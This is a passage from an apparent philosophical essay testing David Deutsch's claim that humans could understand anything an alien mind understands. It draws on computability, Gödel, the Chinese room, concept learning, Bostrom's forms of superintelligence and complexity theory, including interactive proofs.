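But a million was only an example, and the theorem sets no upper limit on c. If the interpreter took 10²⁰ bits, a person reading at an ordinary speed would need about sixteen billion years to read it, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the translated program takes to run. If human and alien thought are both universal in this sense, we could in principle write down anything the aliens can, but it might take so long that nobody would ever finish the first page.

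### Questions that no computer can always answer

Turing knew a quick proof that some kinds of question can't be solved by any general method, but he thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave another.

Suppose a tester could take any machine's number and report correctly whether that machine would go on printing digits for ever. Turing designed a machine, H, that would use the tester on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. H would calculate and print the first digit of the first never-ending machine it found, the second digit of the second, and so on. There are infinitely many of these machines, so H would never run out of digits to print.

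But H has a number too, and eventually reaches it. If H is the fiftieth never-ending machine on the list, it has to print its own fiftieth digit. To find that digit, it has to calculate the first fifty digits that H prints, which include the one it is looking for. So H gets stuck, although the tester has just classified it as never getting stuck. No such tester can exist, and similar reasoning rules out a general test for whether a program will ever stop, a question known as the *halting problem*.

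If alien thinking is computation, this limit applies to aliens as well. They could still be far ahead of us on particular programs. For example, a program that searches for an even number greater than two that isn't the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Aliens might have settled the conjecture long ago. But we could check their proof, and they would still have no method for telling whether any given program stops.

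Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. He showed that if a program can list a set of axioms, and the axioms are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then we can construct a true statement about numbers that they can't prove. They also can't prove their own consistency. Alien mathematics would be incomplete in the same way. The aliens could add axioms and prove more, but so could we, and neither of us would ever have a consistent list with enough axioms to prove every truth about numbers.

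The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that people are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Suppose that a certain machine could prove every mathematical truth that you can. It works from some set of axioms, so there is a true Gödel statement that it can't prove. But you can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true. So you can do something that the machine can't. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. If he is right, Deutsch's principle is false. (Penrose had, as it happens, communicated Deutsch's 1985 paper to the Royal Society.)

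The standard reply to Lucas and Penrose is that Gödel proved only that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, you would also have to know that the axioms are consistent, and you may have no way of knowing this about a system complicated enough to match your own mathematical ability. People also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege was confident of his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them in 1902. I find this reply convincing, because Lucas and Penrose need people to be able to tell reliably whether axioms are consistent, and nobody has shown that they can.

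If the dissent were right and brains used non-computable physics, the argument from computation would no longer show that alien minds are limited to what human minds can work out. Two brains that both used such physics could still differ in what they were able to work out.

### Machines that build machines

A universal computer only rearranges symbols, but von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could make other machines, including copies of itself. He worked with a *cellular automaton*, a grid of squares in which each square changes according to the states of its neighbours. A constructor in this grid is a pattern that follows a program to make other patterns nearby. It can reproduce if it can copy both itself and its program.

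Von Neumann's constructor can't make every pattern. As Dewey explains, some patterns in such grids, called "Garden of Eden" configurations, have no possible predecessor, so no machine could produce them. Von Neumann settled for a constructor that can make any finite pattern of inactive squares, which stay unchanged until an active neighbour disturbs them.

Von Neumann's proof is about a grid whose rules he chose. Constructor theory, which Deutsch and the physicist Chiara Marletto have developed from Deutsch's distinction between possible and impossible changes, is about our own universe. It gives a precise way to ask whether a universal constructor could exist, but no one has yet used it to answer the question.

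Deutsch has used the idea to improve on Turing's kind of imitation. A programmable constructor can build a copy of another machine and hand later inputs over to it, rather than simulating the machine step by step. The only extra resources needed are those used to build the copy once. Dewey proved that, given a universal constructor and resource use that adds up in the ordinary way, some universal computers can match any other computer with only a fixed amount of extra resources.

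For the real world, Dewey offers only plausibility arguments, and only for the weaker claim that a machine could build anything humanity could ever build. This seems a modest assumption, because people are biological machines and already use machines to make most of their machines. But it doesn't help with aliens, who might have devices that humanity could never build and that Dewey's constructor might not be able to build either. And even if people could copy an alien brain, the copy might be no easier to understand than the original.

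### Finite brains

No real machine has the endless tape of a Turing machine. A laptop with n bits of storage has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for long enough without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. A brain has limited storage too, so it can't strictly be computationally universal on its own, although *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* states flatly that humans are. An alien with a bigger brain could do computations in its head that no human could do in theirs.

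Deutsch accepts that real computers only approximate universal ones. He told Pinker that his own computer differed from a universal Turing machine only in having a finite memory and eventually breaking down. They weren't reaching those limits, he said, so for their purposes it was behaving exactly as a universal machine would.

When a task does reach the limit, the solution is to add storage. The working part of Turing's machine stays the same size however long the tape is. A computation that finishes uses only a finite amount of tape, so the machine can start with a finite tape and be given more whenever it runs out. People can add storage in the same way, with notebooks and disks. The million tons of hydrogen in Deutsch's cube of intergalactic space suggest that they would not soon run out of material.

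Humans might eventually run out of memory for some computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. But aliens would face the same limit, so it wouldn't put them ahead of us in principle.

It matters more that the extra storage is outside the head. Turing imagined a mathematical paper so long that it contained a Theorem 157767733443477. A reader looking for that theorem couldn't recognise its number at a glance and would have to compare it with others figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. This makes no difference to calculation, because the reader still finds the right theorem. But an alien who could hold the whole paper in mind at once might see how its theorems fit together while the human reader was still looking for one of them.

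## Does being able to compute anything mean being able to understand anything?

Suppose an alien wrote out its reasoning about a theory as a list of rules for handling symbols. A human with enough time and paper could follow the rules and reach the alien's conclusion without knowing what the theory was about. Deutsch's argument from computation treats understanding as a kind of computing, so he needs to explain what is missing in this case and why people could always supply it.

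### Rules without understanding

In 1980, Searle described a similar case, in which he is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by shape and passes out whichever characters the rules specify. If the rules were good enough, the people outside would think they were talking to a Chinese speaker. But Searle still wouldn't understand a word, and he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

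The Church–Turing thesis covers only methods that demand "no insight, intuition or ingenuity", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. So it guarantees only that humans can do the part of an alien's work that requires no understanding.

A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, used the Ackermann function to make this point. The function has three rules, where m and n are greater than zero:

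- A(0, n) = n + 1, which also holds when n is zero
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

Anyone can use these rules to find, in fewer than thirty steps, that A(2, 2) is 7. But A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(4, 3) has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The contributor thought they could probably compute A(5, 5) with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. To understand something, they would have to form opinions about it and fit it into their picture of the world.

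They added that people can understand some things without computing them. For example, someone computing A(5, 5) by following the rules would still be far from finished when the sun died, but we can work out its last digit in a minute. The number is three less than a power of two whose exponent is a multiple of four. All such powers (16, 256, 4,096 and so on) end in 6, so A(5, 5) ends in 3.

This shortcut works because the function has a pattern. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper about understanding artificial neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with finding patterns that shorten a description. One equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. But they doubt that every shorter description helps. A zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

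Universality may also be too common to explain what is special about minds. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that visits a planet covered in swirling patterns and then Earth. His principle of computational equivalence implies that nothing on Earth is computationally more sophisticated than the swirls, and he is willing to call them an alien intelligence. Deutsch can't agree, because he thinks that not even chimpanzees explain anything. He must therefore think explainers have something that most universal systems lack.

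That extra thing might be how the computation works. A paper whose title begins *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church–Turing thesis* accepts that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine, but denies that this makes all programming languages equivalent except in efficiency. If that is right, two minds could be able to compute the same things and still differ in a way that matters to understanding.

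### Could the whole system understand?

Many of Searle's critics reply that he is only one part of the room. A computer's processor doesn't understand Chinese either, but the whole system of processor, program and memory might. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The critics can say that his head would now contain a second set of thoughts, in Chinese, which the English-speaking Searle knows nothing about.

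If Searle is right, nobody understands the alien's theory when a human works through the rules. If his critics are right, the system of human, rules and paper understands it, but the human, who is in effect simulating the alien by hand, doesn't. Either way, the exercise doesn't establish Deutsch's claim that a person could understand the theory.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers suggested a way to count the paper as part of the person. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), they imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto, like Inga, already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. He always has the notebook with him, uses it without hesitation and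 trusts what he has written in it, so it serves as his memory.

If "The Extended Mind" is right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, Deutsch can say that a person's mind grows with better tools. But Otto can read his notes, and he knows what a museum is. Filling the notebook with alien symbols he couldn't understand would not give him the alien's beliefs, just as carrying a Chinese encyclopedia would not teach him Chinese history if he couldn't read Chinese.

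Deutsch's remark about Einstein's pencil avoids this problem, because Einstein understood what he wrote. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another contributor pointed out that the important results went back into Einstein's brain, where he could reason further with them. The contributor contrasted this with teaching their kindergarten self how group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, applies to semiconductors. The child could have learned to perform each operation, but would have had no idea why and couldn't have worked out a forgotten step.

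That child later understood the subject, with much the same brain. The example supports Deutsch, since it shows that failing to understand something today doesn't prove that a mind can never understand it. The contributor even agreed that they might come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to their brain until it felt like part of them. But that future self might be unable to explain its discoveries to the present one. And if most of the understanding depended on the added hardware, we would learn little about what a human mind can do.

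A defender of Deutsch objected in the same discussion that Deutsch never equates computing with understanding. Deutsch argues separately that minds don't differ in quality, and he wouldn't need that argument if computing and understanding were the same. This is a fair reading of Deutsch, but it leaves him with a problem. The clerk with the rulebook ought to understand if understanding is just computing, but if understanding is something narrower, the theory of computation no longer gives us a reason to believe that people can understand everything.

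### Someone has to find the right idea

A universal computer can run any program someone gives it, but an explainer has to come up with new explanations. So even if a human brain is capable of producing every possible explanation, people might never think of the right one.

People may never reach every idea, even if they create new ones without end, because an endless supply can still have gaps. A program that prints 2, 4, 6 and so on never runs out of new numbers, but it will never print 7. Similarly, people might go on producing new theories for ever and still miss a true theory that no human would think of.

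In principle, a person could get round such a gap by trying every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, because any theory that anyone can write down is somewhere on the list. But there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, and a computer that had checked a trillion every second since the Big Bang would have got through only about 10³⁰. Even with unlimited time, the person would have to understand the right theory to recognise it among a vast number of plausible wrong ones.

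Aliens could spare us the search by telling us the answer. But according to Deutsch, a student has to re-create every idea that a teacher tries to pass on, as the child who learns to make fire does, rather than copy it from the teacher's mind. If there are ideas that people could never guess, even with hints, then on Deutsch's theory aliens couldn't teach them to us.

Deutsch's defenders often ask critics to name something that a universal explainer could never understand. Critics reply that the burden of proof is on the defenders. Someone who doubts that people can jump any height doesn't have to say exactly which height is impossible. Anyone who had set the limit at 2 metres would have been wrong, since the men's high jump record rose from 2 metres in 1912 to 2.45 metres in 1993, but that doesn't show that people can jump any height. In the same way, a long run of successful explanations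 doesn't prove that people can explain everything.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Deutsch. We can explain why people can't jump over houses by calculating how much energy human muscles can deliver, but nobody has a similar explanation of a limit on human understanding. Deutsch also sees universality as the best explanation of past success, not as an extrapolation from it. But the critics are right that he is making the larger claim, and the history of science fits the smaller one equally well.

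### Can anyone learn a new concept?

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that people can learn new concepts. In a typical experiment, a psychologist shows people shapes and tells them which ones are "daxes", until they work out that a dax is anything small or red. Fodor noticed that people must already be able to think "small or red" to test whether that is what "dax" means. So they learn what the word means, but they don't get a new concept.

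People can build a concept such as "small or red" out of simpler ones. Fodor argued in 1975 that a concept not made of others is harder to learn, because a learner would already need the concept to state a hypothesis about what it applies to. He concluded that no one can learn a language with more expressive power than the one they already think in. He later added that few ordinary concepts can be defined using simpler ones, so nearly all of them must be innate, including the concept of a carburettor. If he was right, aliens born with different basic concepts could have thoughts we could never learn to have.

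*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) argues that Fodor misunderstood what a learner gains. It holds that human minds are Turing-universal and that concepts are computations. Adding new basic operations to a universal system doesn't increase what it can compute, so learning can't give people more expressive power. People learn a new concept by finding it among the computations their minds could already express.

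They also reject Fodor's assumption that a concept with no definition has no parts. A letter in a computer's memory is made of bits, not smaller letters. The concept of a dachshund might likewise consist of computations far too simple to be concepts themselves. If so, people could build new concepts out of these parts.

A mind with limited memory can increase its practical power by learning. Suppose it can combine at most five symbols at once, but some concept needs six. It can group three symbols under one new name and the other three under another, then combine the two names. Psychologists call this *chunking*, and it supports Deutsch's view that we can often overcome a small memory with better knowledge.

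Rule and Piantadosi then propose to measure how far a mind already has a concept. Let T(c) be the information needed to specify concept c, and R(c) the information that the learner still has to get from outside. Then

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

They illustrate this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if someone types in nearly all of that information. Another word processor might also have nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which adds a chapter. The user then has to supply only the right order, which takes about 57 bits. Both programs can display any text, so they have the same expressive power, but the second already contains almost the whole book.

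A mind may be worse equipped to learn some concepts than a blank slate would be. A young indigo bunting, a North American songbird, learns to navigate by watching the night sky. The mechanism it uses could probably never form the concept of a carburettor, however much information it received. In that case R(c) is infinite, and Rule and Piantadosi call the concept *anti-possessed*. They suggest that relativity may be mildly anti-possessed in humans. We tend to think of space and time in Newton's way, so we may need much more information to learn Einstein's theory than it takes to state it.

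This paper helps Deutsch against anyone who thinks that a species is stuck with the concepts it was born with. If concepts are computations and human minds are universal, a human mind could express any alien concept. But Deutsch already assumed something very similar, so he can't count the paper as independent proof. Rule and Piantadosi also claim more than their evidence supports. They point out that people can learn to use universal systems such as programming languages, and infer that people can create and analyse effectively any computation. Learning a programming language shows that a person can follow and write some programs, but not that they could invent or understand every program.

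Their measure also shows how an alien concept could be beyond us even if our minds were universal. We could have minds able to express the concept, but R(c) could be so large that no course of lessons would be long enough to teach it. If our way of forming concepts had a gap like the bunting's, R(c) would be infinite. Relativity is encouraging, because millions of students have learned it despite their Newtonian habits, but we chose that example from the theories that people managed to find.

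### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to stating Deutsch's claim as a precise conjecture. They work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the causes inside it. They compare the concepts a machine uses with those humans have. Some of the machine's concepts may be new to us but learnable with effort, translation or a good explanation. An *alien concept* is one that affects what the machine does but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. The same definition would work for a being from another planet.

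They call their conjecture the *principle of explanatory optimism*. It concerns intelligences whose knowledge falls within "some explanatory complexity class". In its strong form, everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence is understandable to humans, given enough time and suitable tools. In its weak form, most of it is. They say that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form, because researchers can't explain a machine whose main concepts they can't grasp.

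But a field can depend on a conjecture that turns out to be false, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for this one. They leave any proof to future work, along with the definition of an explanatory complexity class. What the strong principle claims depends on that definition. If the class includes only intelligences that humans can understand, the principle is trivially true. If it includes every possible intelligence, the principle is the same as Deutsch's claim and just as hard to prove. If there are several classes, an advanced civilisation could belong to a higher one than ours, and the principle would not apply to it.

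The weak form is easier to believe but would settle less about aliens. Even if it were true, we might understand 99 per cent of what an alien civilisation does, including its farming, transport and most of its engineering, but not its fundamental physics.

Whatever the definition turns out to be, a proof would have to cover more than predicting behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a machine from one that also matches the machine's internal steps, and they want the second. By that standard, we could learn to predict every move an alien makes and still not understand its reasons.

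### Are humans general or specialised?

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public about how general human intelligence is. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence made no sense. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

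LeCun's example was chess, which he said people play badly because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves. Hassabis found it more impressive that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, and cited the no-free-lunch theorem. But he said brains are approximate Turing machines, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

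David Wolpert and William Macready named the "no free lunch" theorem in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorem is that no method of learning is better than any other on average over all possible problems. For example, a box might have four buttons, each of which turns on either a red light or a green one. A learner presses three and has to predict the colour of the fourth. One learner sensibly predicts the colour that has come up most often, and another predicts the other colour. The box can be wired in sixteen ways. Any result of the first three presses leaves two possible wirings, one with red on the last button and one with green. Each learner is right for one of the two, so both are right for eight of the sixteen.

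The sensible learner does better in real life because real boxes tend to have patterns. In general, a learner can do well on some kinds of problem only by doing worse on others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the theorem to show that nobody can learn from raw data without first making some assumptions.

A simple calculation shows how specialised a brain has to be. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares can show about 10³⁰ different pictures. A rule for sorting these pictures into two groups has to assign each one to a group, so a typical rule takes about 10³⁰ bits to write down. The human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ connections between its cells. Even if each connection stored a thousand bits, the brain couldn't hold one typical rule.

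According to a report on Webull, a share-trading platform, LeCun later replied along these lines, accepting that the brain is Turing complete in theory but saying it is very inefficient at most computational problems. He also called the disagreement largely a matter of words. That seems right as far as it goes, since Hassabis was talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun about what real brains do.

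But neither the theorem nor the calculation shows that aliens could understand more than we can. A typical rule for sorting the pictures has no pattern, so there is nothing about it to explain. An alien with a brain a billion times the size of ours couldn't store such a rule either. Aliens would also be subject to the same physical laws as us, so the theorem's average over all possible problems doesn't describe their situation or ours.

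Being bad at chess is also different from being unable to understand it. The people who wrote the first chess programs to beat world champions couldn't have beaten those champions themselves, but they understood how their programs searched for moves. Deutsch cares about explanation, while LeCun treats intelligence as the ability to predict the results of actions and plan with those predictions. LeCun has since put more weight on novelty, saying in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) that people show real intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training. By that standard, humans' invention of chess supports the view that their intelligence is general more strongly than their poor play supports the view that it is specialised.

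LeCun has a stronger point about how we judge ourselves. In February 2026 he said that people think they are general because they can only imagine problems they can understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. This is slightly overstated, since physicists could describe superconductivity for decades before they could explain it. But if there were problems we couldn't even state, we would never count them among our failures.

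The theorem helps show what Deutsch still has to prove. Two civilisations with very different assumptions could still arrive at the same theory if each gave it some chance of being true, because enough evidence can turn even a very small chance into near certainty. But a learner who gives a theory no chance will never accept it, whatever the evidence. A universal computer can run either kind of learner, so knowing that our brains are universal doesn't tell us which kind we are.

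## Could greater speed and memory amount to a different kind of mind?

Deutsch accepts that aliens might think faster and remember more than people, but he counts these as differences of degree that technology can remove. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took them more seriously. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described how a mind could greatly surpass ours in speed, in numbers or in quality.

### Bostrom's three forms

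A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as a particular brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his estimate that an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four years contain about 35,000 hours, and a ten-thousandth of that is three and a half hours, so the thesis figure is right. A thousand years of thought would take about five weeks at that speed, or one working day at a million times human speed.

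Bostrom also imagined a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind would watch sinking towards the carpet for several hours. That estimate is a little high, because a fall of one metre takes under half a second and would seem to last about 75 minutes.

The factor of ten thousand comes from comparing hardware. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a transistor can switch about ten million times for each time a neuron fires. Even if a computer needed a thousand switches in a row to reproduce one firing, a digital brain would still be ten thousand times faster than ours. This shows that the parts are fast enough, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to put them together.

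A fast mind would still have to wait for the rest of the world. Bacteria that grow overnight would seem to it to take nearly fourteen years. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might partly cope by being tiny or virtual, but that wouldn't make the bacteria grow faster. In five weeks it would do a thousand years of thinking but gather only five weeks of evidence, so it would probably get further ahead of us in mathematics than in biology.

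A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, explains that it does best at work its members can divide among themselves. It can improve by organising its members better or by adding more, though adding more may not help much. In the group's discussion, one contributor estimated that the number of important advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each of their experiments had to be much more complicated than the last. The estimate is rough, but on either explanation, aliens with a thousand times as many scientists as us might be far less than a thousand times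 as productive.

A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. For example, some people with good eyesight and ordinary intelligence can't recognise faces, and thinking faster wouldn't let them do it. There might be other mental abilities that no human has. The novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would produce a human insight. Deutsch can agree that it wouldn't, because he thinks animals lack the program for creating explanations.

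In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo include Bostrom's condition that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. A slow species with concepts we could never learn therefore wouldn't qualify, although it would be a clearer counterexample to Deutsch's view than any fast one.

Bostrom argued that the three forms differ only in their *direct reach*, the tasks each can do well itself. Their *indirect reach* is the same because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could spend thousands of subjective years learning to design a better mind, and a better mind could design faster computers. By the same reasoning, people share this indirect reach if they can ever build a superintelligence of any form.

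This claim is about what a mind can bring about, whereas Deutsch's similar-sounding claim that all explainers are alike is about what a mind can understand. A civilisation could build a quality superintelligence and then be unable to follow its thoughts, just as two parents with no ear for music can have a daughter who composes symphonies.

### How many things can a person hold in mind?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that a big enough difference in memory would amount to a difference in kind. He compares people, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that can hold a trillion. The machine's memory would be finite but would seem infinite to us, and he thinks that in practice we would be unable to understand some of its explanations.

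The figure of seven comes from the psychologist George Miller, who noted in 1956 that people can repeat back about seven digits or words. The number fell when later experiments prevented people from rehearsing or grouping the items. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review put it at about four, which is still a common estimate of how many things a person can hold in *working memory*, meaning keep in mind and use at once. Some psychologists doubt that working memory has a fixed number of places, and think that people spread a limited resource more thinly over more items.

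Practice can greatly improve memory for familiar material. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues reported on a student whose digit span rose from about seven to 79 after some 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and turned the digits into running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. But when the researchers gave him letters, his span fell back to about six. He had learned to fit more digits into each place in his working memory by chunking, which works only where there are patterns to learn, but his working memory was no larger than before.

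Chunking may not make up for a gap as large as Yampolskiy's. Four items form six pairs, and a person can consider them all in a moment. A trillion items form about 5 × 10²³ pairs. Even with the items written on paper, a person comparing one pair every second would need about a million times the present age of the universe to get through them all.

Yampolskiy then compares people to *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states and no tape, which can't do everything a Turing machine can. He concludes that people and superintelligent machines are "not in the same class of automata", but adds that they would be in theory, given infinite time. A machine with room for a trillion items is also finite, so strictly it belongs in the same class as people. Yampolskiy can only mean that it could do far more in the time available.

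He also argues that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a neural network considers a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. The applicant would learn very little from a list of all hundred facts and their weights. An explanation that gave only the two most important facts would be easy to understand, but it would omit 98 others that might have changed the decision.

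This argument relies on too strict a standard for explanation. An ocean has far more possible states than a brain, yet people understand the tides without following every drop. The argument also doesn't show that people are worse off than other minds. Yampolskiy says that another machine would have the same trouble, and that a system might not understand its own decisions. If an alien's decision depends on a billion small factors with no pattern, the alien has no explanation that we are missing.

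Accurate explanations that are too long are a better example. Yampolskiy imagines a chess program that gives up its queen because it can force checkmate in twelve moves. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, a full explanation contains 177,147 lines of play.

### When extra speed hardly helps

*Computational complexity theory* studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) expects this growth to matter more to philosophy than the older question of what computers can do with unlimited time.

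The number of steps a task takes grows *polynomially* if it is no more than some fixed power of the size of the input. School multiplication is polynomial, at about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. The number of steps grows *exponentially* if each extra unit of size multiplies it. Counting up to a number is exponential in the number of digits, because each extra digit makes the count about ten times longer. Nobody could ever count up to a thousand-digit number, even though anyone can write one down in a few minutes.

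Suppose the largest problem we can solve in the time we are willing to wait has size 30, and aliens think a million times faster. If the time needed grows as the cube of the size, they can manage size 3,000, because a problem 100 times as large takes 100³, or a million, times as long. But if the time doubles with every extra unit of size, they can only manage about size 50, because twenty doublings multiply the time by about a million. Aliens who thought a trillion times faster than us would only reach about size 70.

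So the same speed advantage would be overwhelming on some problems and almost worthless on others. The distinction between polynomial and exponential methods is only a rough guide to what is practical, since a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless. Still, Aaronson reports that polynomial methods have usually turned out to be practical and exponential ones impractical.

Many problems seem hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but would take longer to find those two factors if they started with 1,591. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time *P*, and the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time *NP*. Nobody has proved that the classes differ, but almost all experts assume they do. Aaronson goes further and assumes that no physical device, including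 a quantum computer, can solve the hardest NP problems in polynomial time, which would mean that aliens can't either.

Finding mathematical proofs is one of those hardest problems. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find a proof of a given length if one exists. If there is no polynomial method, a civilisation a million times faster than ours could search exhaustively only for proofs about twenty binary symbols longer than we could. It might find longer ones in other ways, but we could check them line by line.

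Those other ways would matter more than speed. A person sees immediately that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with no two sharing. Aaronson says that the standard puzzle-solving programs of his day, given the same problem as a logical formula, would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. They would do this without detecting the pattern, even though they examine possibilities millions of times faster than a person.

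An alien might be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of those programs. This comparison is perhaps the clearest picture we have of a quality superintelligence. It partly supports Deutsch, because a person can explain to a child in one sentence why the pigeons won't fit. But some of the patterns that aliens notice might be much harder to teach.

Aaronson also gives reasons to doubt that we can ignore time and memory when we ask what a mind understands. He suggests that knowing Spanish means being able to answer an unlimited range of questions in a reasonable time. Someone who needed a century to work out each sentence wouldn't know Spanish, even if every sentence were correct.

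An enormous table could list every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply at each point. Aaronson generously assumes two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. The table is therefore finite, though far too big to fit in the observable universe, and it could pass for a person. Some critics of Searle say the table would understand nothing, but a compact program that gave the same replies would have to contain concepts and ways of reasoning. If they are right, two systems can give identical answers even though only the one that uses less memory has a mind. Aaronson finds this idea interesting but doesn't commit to it. Deutsch could accept it, since he thinks the program is what matters.

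### Convinced without knowing why

Asking questions can let us check more than reading a proof would. Aaronson (2008), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, told his students that a superintelligent alien could, by answering our questions, convince us that White has a winning strategy in chess.

Complexity theorists call the weak questioner Arthur and the all-powerful but untrustworthy prover Merlin. Suppose Merlin claims that two networks, each with ten thousand dots joined by many lines, are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. Arthur can't try every rearrangement. Instead he picks one network at random, shuffles its dots and asks Merlin which network it was. If the networks differ, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same, Merlin can only guess, and he would guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. The test works as long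 as Merlin can't see which network Arthur picks.

Arthur ends up confident that the networks differ, but he doesn't know how. Merlin only ever told him which network Arthur had picked, which Arthur already knew.

*IP*, short for interactive proof, is the class of questions for which Arthur can check a "yes" answer by questioning Merlin, using random numbers and polynomial time. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. It is very large because a computer can reuse memory but not time. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the main idea for proving that IP = PSPACE, and Adi Shamir completed the proof.

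A simpler case illustrates their idea. Merlin claims that no setting of the switches *x* and *y* makes the statement "*x* and *y* are both on" true. He is lying, because the statement is true when both switches are on.

1. Arthur turns the statement into arithmetic, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so it becomes *x* × *y*. If he adds up its values for all four settings, he gets the number of settings that work, so Merlin is claiming that the total is 0. With 300 switches, the sum would have more terms than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Arthur couldn't do it himself.
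2. Arthur asks Merlin to leave *x* open, add up the values for both settings of *y*, and send the resulting formula. The honest answer is *x*. Arthur puts in 0 and then 1 and adds the results, which should give the claimed total. The honest formula would give 1 and expose the lie, so Merlin sends 2*x* − 1, which gives 0.
3. Arthur replaces *x* with a random number, say 17. Merlin's formula gives 33 and the honest one gives 17, so Merlin now has to defend the false claim that the remaining total is 33. Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. If Arthur chooses from a million numbers, at most one of them would save Merlin.
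4. They do the same for *y*. The honest formula is 17*y*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 17, so Merlin sends 33*y*. Arthur picks 5, and Merlin's formula gives 165. Arthur can now put 17 and 5 into *x* × *y* himself. He gets 85, and Merlin is caught.

With 300 switches there would be 300 rounds, and the formulas would usually be curves that can cross more than once, but Arthur could still do his part. Shamir extended the method to claims such as "White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move", and so on to the end of the game. Aaronson describes this as turning chess into a different game, played with polynomials, in which one side's best strategy is to move at random. If we made the random moves and the alien still won, we should believe it could beat any opponent at chess.

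We would then be almost certain that White can win at chess, but we wouldn't know which moves to play. A civilisation could convince us of many truths like this without explaining any of them, and Deutsch's claim is about explanations.

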